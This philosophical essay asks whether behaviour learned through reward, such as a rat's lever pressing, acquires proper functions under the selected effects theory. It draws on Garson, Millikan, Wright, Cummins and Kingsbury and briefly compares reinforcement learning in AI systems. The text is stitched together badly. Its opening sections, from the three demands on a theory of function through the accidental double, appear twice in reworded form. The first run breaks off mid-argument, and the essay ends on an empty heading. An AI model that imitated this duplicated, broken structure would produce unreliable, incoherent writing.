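# Does behaviour learned through reward acquire proper functions, and do trained systems thereby have goals?

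## What a function is, and how reward changes behaviour

In biology, the function of a thing is what the thing is for. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about what makes that so. On one leading view, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that is why hearts were passed on. The usual examples are organs and instincts, which evolved, but animals also learn. When a rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it presses more often from then on. Is the pressing for getting food, in the sense in which the heart is for pumping blood?

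The question is whether the rat's lever pressing has a purpose in the way a heart does. A heart is for pumping blood, even though it has no desires. If the pressing has a purpose of this kind, it has it whatever goes on in the rat's mind, so the rat's desire for food doesn't answer the question. The same question arises for computer systems that engineers train by reward, where it is much less clear that there are any desires.

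### Three demands on a theory of function

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Justin Garson lists three things philosophers commonly want a theory of function to explain. One is the difference between a function and a lucky accident. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses. Both effects are useful, but only the first is a function, and a theory should explain why.

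Functions also serve as explanations. When the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that a function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes. This seems odd, because stripes have to exist before they can deter anything, so the explanation uses an effect to account for the existence of its own cause.

Things with functions can also malfunction. A broken arm still has its function but cannot perform it. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, and Garson uses the word with no ethical meaning, only to say that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) puts most emphasis on malfunction. Its examples include a can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it, a diseased heart that cannot pump, and a mating display that attracts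 no mate. The mating display is a problem for many theories because quite possibly most displays of a given kind fail, and then what they typically achieve does not show what they are for.

Anyone who holds that a rat presses a lever for food has to answer three questions. Why is the press for food rather than for its other effects, such as making a click or exercising a forelimb? How can the food explain the press if it arrives afterwards? If the dispenser jams and no food comes, has the press failed, or has it just had a different result?

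### The selected effects theory

On the selected effects theory, the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Suppose that flies bit the striped ancestors of today's zebras less than the unstriped ones, and that the striped animals left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. Then deterring flies is a function of the stripes. The standard term for what a thing is for, as opposed to whatever it happens to do, is "proper function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes a stricter definition for the parts of organisms, from Karen Neander, one of the theory's founders. In her version, an item's proper function is whatever items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their kin pass on genes, and thereby led natural selection to favour the genes behind the item.

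On this account, lucky accidents are not functions. Zebra stripes entertain guests on safari, but that is not their function because it never helped zebras leave more foals. The account also doesn't require later effects to explain earlier causes, since today's stripes are explained by deterrence that happened generations ago, in other zebras. In a later paper, *Functions and Populations*, Garson argues that past deterrence is part of the reason why stripes occur among zebras at all. He doubts that it explains why one particular zebra, Amadi, has them, because that depends on the genes Amadi inherited and how they played out in development. A trait can also be rare and still have a function. About one in a hundred male ruffs, a wading bird, looks like a female, and on Garson's account the features that make up this disguise have functions.

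The theory explains malfunction with almost no further assumptions. A trait's function depends on its history, so a trait can have a function even when its present condition prevents it from performing that function. Garson compares having a function with being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends on where a thing came from. Some defenders of the theory count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, yet nobody thinks flippers are for flying.

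Millikan's definition covers more than Neander's. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and if it exists because they had that effect. She also allows "derived" functions, for things produced by a device whose own function is carried out by producing them. The definition doesn't mention genes, and Millikan means it to cover learned behaviour, customs, words and tools as well as kidneys. The rat's behaviour could therefore have a proper function on her theory, though not on a theory about natural selection alone.

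### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The selected effects theory grew out of a shorter and looser idea that Larry Wright proposed in a 1973 article called "Functions". In his 1976 wording, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats this idea as the turning point of the debate. Earlier writers, including Carl Hempel, had wanted a functional explanation to work as a deduction, but nobody can deduce the existence of hearts from the fact that blood circulates, since an artificial pump would circulate it too. Wright dropped that requirement and held that an explanation need only rule out some of the alternatives. He also insisted that a benefit is a function only if the thing is there because of the benefit, so holding up glasses is not a function of the nose.

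Wright wanted his formula to fit both organs and artifacts, and to be one that even a creationist could use, so he left selection out of it. Christopher Boorse showed the problem with this in a 1976 reply. In his example, a scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. The scientist notices, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet it would be absurd to say that the leak is for releasing gas.

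The example does not need a scientist. In Godfrey-Smith's version, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock and would wash away if it did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, so by the formula the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded this case in 2010 and amended the formula to require that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect.

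Selected effects theorists instead require more history. The leak in the hose keeps itself going through its effects, but it is not descended from earlier leaks that released gas, and it did not win out over rival leaks that released less. Some newer theories don't require selection, and allow a part to get a function by contributing to an organised system and so to its own persistence. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that these theories also attribute functions far too freely.

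Wright's use of the present tense also causes problems. If pumping has to be a consequence of the heart's being there, a heart that cannot pump does not seem to have pumping as its function. Wright also denied that "because it does Z" was short for "because things like it have done Z in the past", so Millikan objects that he has no account of how a truth about what a thing does now could cause the thing to be there now. In her own account, "because" refers to ordinary historical causes.

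As Godfrey-Smith points out, adding lineages to the formula makes it harder to apply to learning. Wright's version fits learning rather well. When an animal learns, some state of its brain may come to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the world, so the state is where it is because of what it does. It is much harder to see that state as the latest in a line of copies. The requirement that rules out a function for the leaking hose could therefore also rule out one for the rat's lever pressing.

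### Functions as causal roles

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought it was a mistake to try to explain why a thing is there. His model is the assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker may also be able to whistle, but his function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. In general, a part has a function relative to an account of how the system containing it does something. The part must be able to perform the function, and the account must appeal to its doing so. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body.

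Cummins used an example from biology to argue against the historical view. Some single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. Marine species have one too, though they need to retain water. Cummins argues that in both cases the vacuole is there because the organism's inherited genetic plan specifies it, regardless of what it does for the organism. Natural selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". This seems right about the individual organism, and it is close to what Garson concedes about Amadi. But it doesn't refute the claim about populations, which is all that selected effects theorists need. If most zebras are striped because selection removed the plain ones, then what stripes did is part of why there are so many striped zebras.

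Cummins's account also assigns functions too easily. Millikan observes that clouds have a function in his sense, since they make rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. Cummins anticipated a similar problem with the heart's contribution to the overall noise of the circulatory system. He replied that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and their organisation explains much of what the whole does. He accepted that this is a matter of degree.

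The two approaches differ most over malfunction. On Cummins's definition, a thing has a function only if it can perform it, so a part that cannot do its usual job does not have that job as its function. Godfrey-Smith thinks this approach can still allow for malfunction, by counting a part as malfunctioning when it cannot do what other parts of its kind do in such systems. That works for a diseased heart among healthy ones, but less well for a mating display that usually fails. It also assumes that the broken item belongs to the same kind as the working ones, which is what Millikan wants explained.

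Godfrey-Smith, Millikan and Garson all accept both notions, as answers to different questions. Someone who states the function of myelin, the sheath around some nerve cells, may be explaining why the sheath is there or how a brain sends signals quickly over long distances. The rat's pressing clearly has a function in Cummins's sense, relative to an account of how the rat feeds itself in the chamber. Even the first press had that function, though it may have been an accident. So the dispute is about whether learned behaviour has functions in the historical sense, which is not obvious.

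### The accidental double

If functions depend on history, two things can be exactly alike but have different functions. Millikan imagines drifting molecules that come together by chance, right beside a person, to form an exact double of that person. On her theory, pumping is not the function of the organ that pumps in the double's chest, and when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. This is because the double was not copied from anything, and nothing with a function of its own produced it. Any theory that bases functions only on how a thing is now, including Cummins's, gives the double the same functions as the original, and Millikan admits that many people find this obviously correct.

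She accepts the result anyway, for two reasons. The first is that her definition is meant to say what a function is, not how people use the word, just as the chemist's definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79 says what gold is, whatever marks people use to identify it. People who understand purposes perfectly well would mistake the double for something with functions, as fluent English speakers can mistake fool's gold for gold. In the actual world, she argues, nothing so intricately organised has ever turned up without the right history, so present organisation is an excellent sign of function. But it isn't what makes something have a function, just as turning litmus paper red is an excellent sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

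Her other reason goes back to malfunction, and I think most of the argument's force is here.

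## What a function is, and how reward changes behaviour

In biology, the function of a thing is what the thing is for. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about what makes that so. On one leading view, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this is why hearts were passed on. The usual examples are organs and instincts, which evolved, but animals also learn new behaviour. When a rat in a laboratory chamber presses a lever and gets a food pellet, it starts pressing more often. Is the pressing for getting food in the same sense that the heart is for pumping blood?

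The question is whether the rat's pressing has the kind of purpose a heart's pumping has, regardless of what goes on in the rat's mind. The rat's desire for food doesn't answer this, because a heart's pumping has a purpose even though the heart doesn't want anything. The same question arises for computer systems that engineers train by reward, and it is much less clear that those systems have desires.

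### Three demands on a theory of function

Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) lists three things philosophers commonly want a theory of function to explain. One is the difference between a function and a lucky accident. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses. Both effects are useful, but only helping its owner breathe is a function, and a theory should explain why.

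Functions also serve as explanations. When the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that a function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes. This seems odd, because stripes have to exist before they can deter flies, so the explanation uses an effect to account for the existence of its own cause.

A thing can also malfunction, as a broken arm does when it keeps its function but cannot perform it. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, and Garson uses the word only in this sense, with no ethical meaning. Ruth Millikan (1989) emphasises malfunction most in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Her cases include a can opener that cannot open a can however hard anyone forces it, a diseased heart that cannot pump, and a mating display that attracts no mate. The mating display is a problem for many theories because most displays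 of a given kind may well fail, in which case what they typically achieve does not show what they are for.

Anyone who holds that the rat's pressing is for food has to explain why it is not for the click it makes or the exercise it gives a forelimb. They also have to explain how food that arrives after a press can explain that press. Finally, they have to say whether a press has failed at something when the dispenser jams, or has merely had a different result.

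### The selected effects theory

A trait's proper function is what the trait is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. On the selected effects theory, this is the effect for which selection favoured the trait in the past. Suppose that flies bit the striped ancestors of today's zebras less than the unstriped ones, and that the striped animals therefore left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. Then deterring flies is a function of the stripes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes a stricter definition, for the parts of organisms, from Karen Neander, one of the theory's founders. An item's proper function is whatever items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their kin pass on genes, and that thereby led natural selection to favour the genes behind the item.

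This account does not count lucky accidents as functions. Zebra stripes entertain guests on safari, but that is not their function, because it never led any zebra to leave more foals. The account also doesn't require causes to act backwards in time, since the deterrence that explains today's stripes happened generations ago, with other zebras. In a later paper, *Functions and Populations*, Garson says that past deterrence is part of the reason why stripes occur among zebras at all. Garson doubts that it explains why one particular zebra, Amadi, has them, because that depends on the genes Amadi inherited and how they affected Amadi's development. A trait can also have a function without being common. About one in a hundred male ruffs, a wading bird, looks like a female, and on Garson's account the features that make up this disguise have functions.

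The theory explains malfunction with almost no further assumptions. A trait can have a function it is unable to perform, because it has the function in virtue of its history, while its ability to perform it depends on its present condition. Garson compares having a function with being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends on where a thing came from. Some defenders of the theory count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, yet nobody thinks flippers are for flying.

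Millikan's definition is broader than Neander's. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and if it exists because they had that effect. Things produced by a device whose own function involves producing them can also have proper functions, which she calls "derived". Her definition doesn't mention genes, and she means it to cover learned behaviour, customs, words and tools as well as kidneys. The rat's case is therefore an open question for her theory, though it would not be for a theory about natural selection alone.

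### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The selected effects theory grew out of a shorter, looser idea that Larry Wright proposed in his 1973 article "Functions". In his 1976 wording, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats Wright's proposal as the turning point of the debate. Earlier writers, including Carl Hempel, had wanted a functional explanation to work as a deduction, but nobody can deduce that hearts exist from the fact that blood circulates, since an artificial pump would circulate it too. Wright dropped that requirement and held that an explanation need only rule out some of the alternatives. He also insisted that a benefit is a function only if the thing is there because of that benefit, so supporting glasses is not a function of the nose.

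Wright left selection out of his formula because he wanted it to fit both organs and artifacts, and to make sense even when a creationist used it. In a 1976 reply, Christopher Boorse showed why this omission is a problem. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak and the scientist notices, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but it would be absurd to say that the leak is for releasing gas.

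The example also works without a scientist. In Godfrey-Smith's version, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock and would wash away if it did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. By the formula, the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded this case in 2010 and amended the formula to require that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect.

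Selected effects theorists instead require more history. The leak in the hose keeps itself going through its effects, but it is not descended from earlier leaks that released gas, and it did not win out over rival leaks that released less. In a newer family of theories, a part can get a function by contributing to an organised system and so to its own persistence. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that these theories also assign far too many functions.

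Wright's formula is in the present tense. If pumping has to be a consequence of the heart's being there, it is hard to see how a heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function. Wright denied that "because it does Z" was short for a claim about what things like X had done in the past. Millikan, who uses "because" in its ordinary historical sense, objects that Wright then cannot explain how a truth about what a thing does now could cause the thing to be there now.

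As Godfrey-Smith points out, adding lineages to the formula makes it harder to apply to learning. Wright's version fits learning rather well. When an animal learns, some state of its brain may come to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the world, so the state is there because of what it does. But it is much harder to describe that state as the latest in a line of copies. Requiring a lineage therefore denies a function to the leaking hose, but could also deny one to the rat's lever pressing.

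### Functions as causal roles

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) defines a part's function relative to an explanation of how the system containing it does something. The function is whatever the part can do that the explanation appeals to. An assembly line, for example, can make a product because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task, and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker may also be able to whistle, but that isn't his function on the line because it doesn't help explain how the line makes its product. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes around the body. Cummins thought it a mistake to use functions to explain why a part is there.

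Cummins used a biological example to argue against the historical view. Some single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. Marine species have one too, though they have the opposite problem. Cummins argues that in both cases the vacuole is there because the organism's inherited genetic plan specifies it, regardless of what it does for the organism. Natural selection, he writes, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". This seems right about the individual organism, and it is close to what Garson grants about Amadi. But selected effects theorists need only a claim about populations, which the argument doesn't refute. If most zebras are striped because selection removed the plain ones, then what stripes did is part of why there are so many striped zebras.

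Functions of Cummins's kind are also easy to have. Millikan observes that clouds, which have no purpose, arguably have such a function because they make rain in the water cycle. Cummins anticipated a similar problem with the heart's contribution to the overall noise of the circulatory system. He replied that talk of functions is useful to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts' organisation explains much of what the whole can do. He accepted that this makes the usefulness of such talk a matter of degree.

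The two approaches differ most over malfunction. By Cummins's definition, a thing has a function only if it can perform it, which seems to rule out malfunction. Godfrey-Smith thinks the definition can allow for it, because a part can be said to malfunction when it cannot do what other parts of its kind do in such systems. That works for a diseased heart among healthy ones, but less well for a mating display that usually fails. It also assumes that the broken item belongs to the same kind as the working ones, which is what Millikan wants explained.

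Godfrey-Smith, Millikan and Garson all accept both notions, as answers to different questions. Someone who states the function of myelin, the sheath around some nerve cells, may be explaining why the sheath is there or how a brain sends signals efficiently over long distances. The rat's pressing clearly has a function in Cummins's sense, relative to an account of how the rat feeds itself in the chamber. It had that function from the first press, even if that press was an accident. So the dispute over learned behaviour is about whether it has functions in the historical sense, which is not obvious.

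### The accidental double

If functions depend on history, two things can be exactly alike and still have different functions. Millikan's extreme example is an exact double of a person, formed when randomly drifting molecules happen to come together. The double has something in its chest that pumps, and it scratches where it itches. On her theory, pumping is not that organ's function and the scratching has no function, because the double is not a reproduction of anything and was not produced by anything with a function of its own. On every theory based only on a thing's present state, including Cummins's, the double has the same functions as the original. Millikan admits that this seems obviously correct to many people.

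She accepts the result anyway, and defends it partly by explaining what kind of definition she is offering. She is defining what a function is rather than how people use the word, just as chemists define gold as the element with atomic number 79, whatever marks people use to recognise it. Fool's gold fools people who speak perfectly good English, and the double would fool people who understand purposes perfectly well. She argues that in the actual world nothing so intricately organised has ever turned up without the right history, so present organisation is an excellent sign of function. But organisation isn't what makes something have a function, just as turning litmus paper red is an excellent sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid.

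By itself, that shows only that Millikan is entitled to set the intuition aside. Her more positive reason is that anything with a purpose can fail to fulfil it, and nothing about the double could make any part of it count as malfunctioning. Its resemblance to a normal person does not set a standard for how its parts should work, any more than driftwood becomes an oar by looking like one. Critics will reply that if the thing in the double's chest stopped, the double would die, and surely something would have gone wrong. Millikan can agree that this would be bad for the double, but she has to deny that the organ would have failed at its job. How serious a problem that is for her view depends on how far one trusts judgements about cases that never happen.

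A duplicate of the trained rat, with no training of its own, would press the lever at the same rate and eat the pellets just as eagerly. On the historical view, its first presses would have no function, even if the original rat's presses had the function of getting food. On this view, a behaviour's function depends on how the behaviour came about, and how the animal behaves today is at most evidence of that function.

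### Learning from reward

Operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, is learning in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because of the reward that followed it. In the early experiments, Edward Thorndike shut a cat in a puzzle box with a latch it could release from inside. According to the textbook account in Macmillan's *Operant Conditioning*, the cat at first made many different responses, one of which happened to release the latch. The cat got out and got food, and it was more likely to make that response the next time it was in the box. Thorndike called this the law of effect.

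B. F. Skinner automated the procedure. In his chamber, pressing a lever closes a switch that runs the pellet dispenser, and a recorder logs each press. The B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016) stresses that the link between the response and the food was now arbitrary, and that no one had studied such a link scientifically before. Rats did not evolve among levers that dispense pellets, so if pressing has the function of getting food, that function cannot have come from natural selection acting on lever pressing.

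Experimenters usually encourage the first lever presses instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. In *Optogenetic Dissection of Temporal Dynamics of Amygdala-Striatal Interplay during Risk/Reward Decision Making*, they restricted the rats' food for about five days, gave them about thirty pellets in the home cage beforehand, and sprinkled crushed pellets on the lever. Each press then earned one pellet, until the rat made 60 presses in half an hour. The rate of pressing often climbs over several days, as it did in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, but it can also jump. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty*, Skinner recalls that one reinforcement was enough to establish pressing, with no learning curve, once his rats had come to treat the sound of the dispenser as a reward in its own right.

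When the food stops, the pressing gradually dies away, which psychologists call extinction. When the food comes back, the pressing usually returns much faster than the rat first learned it, according to the review *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*. Some trace of the original learning must therefore survive, though how the brain preserves it is poorly understood. Philosophers who write about functions mostly avoid discussing mechanism. Garson uses "trial and error" to mean any process in which an animal tries out several behaviours, a reward goes along with one of them, and this causes that behaviour to recur more often than the others in that situation. The causal condition excludes cases such as a rat that presses more only because hunger has made it restless.

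Engineers train computer systems in a loosely similar way. Many of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, such as a move in a game, and receives a numerical reward. A training program then changes the system's policy, the stored rule that gives the probability of each output in each situation, so that rewarded outputs become more likely. The system gets a score for the move it made but is not shown the right one. In supervised learning, the training program has the correct output for every input, such as the right label for each photograph, and adjusts the system towards that output even if the system would never have produced it on its own. Developers of large language models usually combine the two methods. They first train the model to predict the next word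 of existing text, which supplies the correct answer, and later reward it for the answers it writes.

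## The claim that reinforcement gives a behaviour its function, and the objection that nothing is copied

Many defenders of the selected effects theory think that learning from reward is a kind of selection, as natural selection is. On this view, if reward has selected a rat's lever pressing over the other things it does, because pressing brings food, then getting food is the function of pressing, even though there was never a gene for lever pressing. Philosophers have made this claim repeatedly since the 1970s, but usually in a page or two, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

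### Who has made the claim

Much of the interest comes from the philosophy of mind, where teleosemantics tries to explain what a belief is about by what the belief is for. On the selected effects theory, a belief can be for something only as a result of selection. Natural selection is sometimes enough. Justine Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) gives the example of a person who hears a dog growl nearby and forms a belief that prepares them to run. People who lacked this tendency were more likely to be eaten. But nobody's distant ancestors benefited from beliefs about protons. If learning is also a selection process, even a belief that new could have a function.

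William Wimsatt made the most general version of the claim in 1972. He wrote that selection processes are not special to biology and appear to be "at the core of teleology and purposeful activity" (quoted in Garson's *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, 2020). Wimsatt meant this as an observation about how the world works, and refused to make selection part of the meaning of "function". He argued that if God made the world, God would have known what to do without trying anything out, and the things God made would still have had functions.

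Millikan's version is the most literal. On her view, as Garson reports it, one instance of a rewarded behaviour is a copy of an earlier instance, in much the same way as one stretch of DNA is a copy of another. Copying matters to her definition of a "direct" proper function, the kind a thing has because of what earlier things of its own kind did. The definition comes from her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, and Christie, Brusse and colleagues reproduce it in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* First, some of the thing's ancestors had the effect in question. Second, among those ancestors and other things unlike them, a certain character went together with the effect, partly because it caused the effect. Third, this correlation helps to explain why the thing now exists. For a lever press, the character is pushing the lever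 down, the effect is getting food, and the unlike things are the rat's sniffing and grooming, which brought no food. The definition fits, provided that earlier presses are ancestors of later ones.

David Papineau claimed in 1984 that mental states can undergo selection within a single lifetime, and in 1987 he gave a general formula, which Kingsbury quotes. To say that something is there in order to have an effect is to say that it is there now because some past selection process favoured it for having that effect. The formula doesn't mention copying. In his example, a child learns the word "blue" as one tendency to form beliefs becomes fixed and its rivals disappear, which can happen without the tendency being copied.

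Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths usually appear in the same lists of supporters, but their support is more qualified. Garson cites Godfrey-Smith's 1992 paper "Indication and Adaptation". However, Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition of function, which Christie and colleagues also quote, applies only to families whose members get some of their properties by copying. Between those two publications, he pointed out how hard it is to see a learned brain state as the latest in a line of copies.

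The passage Garson cites from Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, is about toolmakers who try out various shapes and copy the one that works best, not about reward. Griffiths concludes that there is teleology, or purpose, wherever there is selection, and suggests that the immune system's production of antibodies may be another case. But he ties functions to a trait's effects on survival and reproduction, which leaves it open whether a lever press can reproduce.

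Of these five, Millikan commits herself most plainly to the view that behaviours are copies of one another. Neander, by contrast, accepts only Darwinian selection as a source of biological functions, and on her theory reward gives the rat's pressing no function of its own.

### Garson's argument from parity

In the best argument for the claim, Garson first asks why anyone should believe that natural selection gives traits their functions. His answer is that it meets the three demands: it separates functions from lucky accidents, lets functions explain why traits exist, and allows for malfunction. If that is the reason, then any other process that does these things just as well must give functions too. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how closely learning resembles evolution.

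This is an argument from parity, and it applies only to people who already accept the selected effects theory, so it has no force against Cummins. Even a defender of the theory can reject the argument if they hold the theory for some other reason. One such reason, which a referee suggested to Garson, is that evolutionary biologists sometimes just mean that a trait evolved by natural selection when they say it has a function. Someone who accepts the theory because it matches that usage has no reason to extend it to a rat's learned lever-pressing. Garson grants the point, but replies that philosophers dispute whether biologists do talk this way, and that Millikan and Neander both defend the theory by appealing to malfunction.

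The argument therefore seems to have the right form against Millikan and Neander. Its success depends on how well the lever press meets the three demands, and Garson discusses only one of them, explanation, at any length in relation to learning.

The first demand is easy to meet. When a rat presses a lever, it gets food, makes a click and exercises a forelimb. The food made the rat press more, so getting food is the function of pressing and the exercise is an accidental benefit. The evidence for this function is also better than the evidence for the functions of most organs. An experimenter can disconnect the food dispenser, leave the lever otherwise unchanged, and watch the pressing die away. Nobody can run the same test on zebra stripes by removing biting flies from the environment in which they evolved.

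Garson's definition of trial and error has a small gap, because it requires the reward to accompany the behaviour but not to result from it. Suppose a clock delivers the pellets whatever the rat does, and the first few happen to arrive just as the rat turns left. The rat may then turn left more often because of the pellets. But turning left never produced a pellet, so getting food can't be a selected effect of it. The definition should therefore require the behaviour to cause the reward, as pressing the lever does when the lever works the dispenser.

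Garson relies mainly on an argument about explanation. "Because pressing gets it food" is a good answer to why a rat keeps pressing a lever, and it explains the pressing by citing one of its effects. This doesn't require backward causation, because the food that explains the current press followed earlier presses. In one respect, this explanation is better than the one for zebras' stripes. Garson doubts that what stripes did for past zebras explains why a particular zebra, Amadi, is striped, but the earlier pellets affected this very rat, which probably wouldn't be pressing now without them. Even someone who agrees with Cummins that natural selection explains nothing about individuals can accept that past food explains this rat's behaviour.

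Malfunction is less straightforward. If the dispenser jams, the press still has the function of getting food, because it comes from a history in which pressing got food, and it has failed to perform that function. But the dispenser is broken, not the press, so the press is more like a mating display that attracts nobody than like a diseased heart. A clumsy press, in which the rat's paw slips off the lever before the switch closes, would be a closer parallel to the heart. To count this as a failed press rather than some other movement near a lever, the theory has to connect it with the successful presses, presumably through their shared source in the rat.

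If the dispenser stays jammed, Griffiths's account of vestigial traits, such as the reduced eyes of cave animals, suggests how long pressing keeps its function. Griffiths lets traits keep functions they can't currently perform, because otherwise their functions would come and go with every temporary change in the environment. But a trait becomes a vestige, relative to some function, when it hasn't performed that function for so long that one would expect useful variation to have arisen and the trait to have started wasting away. The equivalent for a rat would be roughly the number of unrewarded presses it takes for pressing to die out. Until then, the rat still presses because pressing used to get it food, so each press has the function of getting food even though it fails to do so.

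### Do functions explain as much as the theory needs?

Griffiths himself later rejected the claim about explanation in a paper with Joshua Christie, Carl Brusse, Pierrick Bourrat and Peter Takacs. They argue that a trait's selected effect explains the trait only if the conditions of selection stay much the same. When those conditions vary, or selection itself changes them, the function in their view gives only a fragment of the explanation and leaves out the important part.

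Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which has a red-headed and a black-headed form. Red-headed birds produce more testosterone and stress hormones, and they fight other birds for nest holes and win. On the selected effects theory, the function of these raised hormone levels is to defeat rivals for nest holes. But as red-headed birds become more common, they spend more time and energy fighting one another and less on their young, and then the black-headed birds do better. Wild populations have about three black-headed birds to each red-headed one. Winning fights doesn't explain why red-headed birds make up a quarter of the population instead of all of it. It also doesn't explain very well why there are any, because in some of the models biologists use for this species, red-headed birds can't keep their numbers up without black-headed ones.

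The way some plants spread out their germination raises a similar problem for Millikan in particular. Some annual plants produce seeds that germinate in different years, so one drought can't kill them all. To explain why this strategy spreads, a biologist has to consider good years and droughts together, and how often each occurs. Millikan's account refers only to the conditions in which a trait has performed its function in the past. Here those would be the good years, or perhaps the droughts, but not the mixture.

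In 1993 Griffiths used contests like the finches' to improve the theory. He pointed out that a trait can acquire a function while it is becoming rarer, and he loosened the definition so that the effect need only be part of a selective explanation of why the trait is still present at all. He and his co-authors now think that this sort of loosening makes the definition too broad. If any relevance to the explanation is enough, the sound of the heart may have a function too, since stethoscopes have saved many lives.

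The paper is about natural selection and doesn't discuss learning from reward. The authors also accept that functions can explain traits in simple cases. If biting flies never change their preference for plain coats, deterring flies does explain why zebras have stripes. A chamber in which every press delivers one pellet looks like a similarly simple case, because the hundredth press brings the same reward as the first. A rat that has eaten enough loses interest in pellets, so pressing makes further pressing less worthwhile, but this hardly matters with a hungry rat and a short session.

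The objection would matter more in a chamber with two levers, each of which became more likely to deliver food the longer the rat left it alone. The rat would do best to divide its presses between them, and "pressing the left lever gets food" wouldn't explain why it pressed the left one a third of the time. I think it would still explain why the rat pressed the left lever at all, since even a rat that ignored the other lever would have got some food from that one. So the objection limits what the function of a press can explain, but in cases like these it doesn't remove the explanation. It also doesn't answer the argument from parity. If Christie and colleagues are right, their point applies to stripes and hormones as much as to lever presses, so it gives no reason to accept functions for stripes and hormones but deny them to lever presses.

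### The pecking pigeon

A philosopher who wants to say that reward selects behaviour in the full sense, rather than just satisfying the same three demands, needs a definition of selection that isn't restricted to genes. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) proposed one in *A general account of selection* to cover biological evolution, the immune system's reaction to foreign molecules, and operant learning. They define selection as "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", in which the interaction makes some things replicate more than others.

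Kingsbury applies the definition to a pigeon in a box with a button that delivers food when pecked. At first the pigeon does many things, such as scratching the floor, and occasionally it happens to peck the button. These behaviours are the variation, and the environment responds to them differently because only pecks at the button bring food. Those pecks gradually become more common and scratching becomes rarer, and the cycle starts again with the new mix of behaviour. Kingsbury concludes that operant conditioning seems to fit the definition, and she says twice that it "may well be" a selection process.

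The doubtful part is replication. The pigeon certainly pecks again, but that doesn't yet make the second peck a replica of the first. Kingsbury thinks "replication" is too strict a word in any case, because it suggests very accurate copying, and natural selection needs only some kind of inheritance. She does insist on copying in a looser sense, because without it hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would count as products of selection. She then proposes three conditions that any copy or descendant must meet:

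1. The copy resembles the original in some respects.
2. The original is a cause of the copy's existence.
3. At least some of the resemblance depends on the original, so that if the original had been different in those respects, the copy would have been different too.

These three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for copying. The food someone ate last week may have given them the energy to get this week's food. This week's stomach contents then meet all three conditions, but nobody would call them a copy of last week's.

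### Objections that apply only to beliefs

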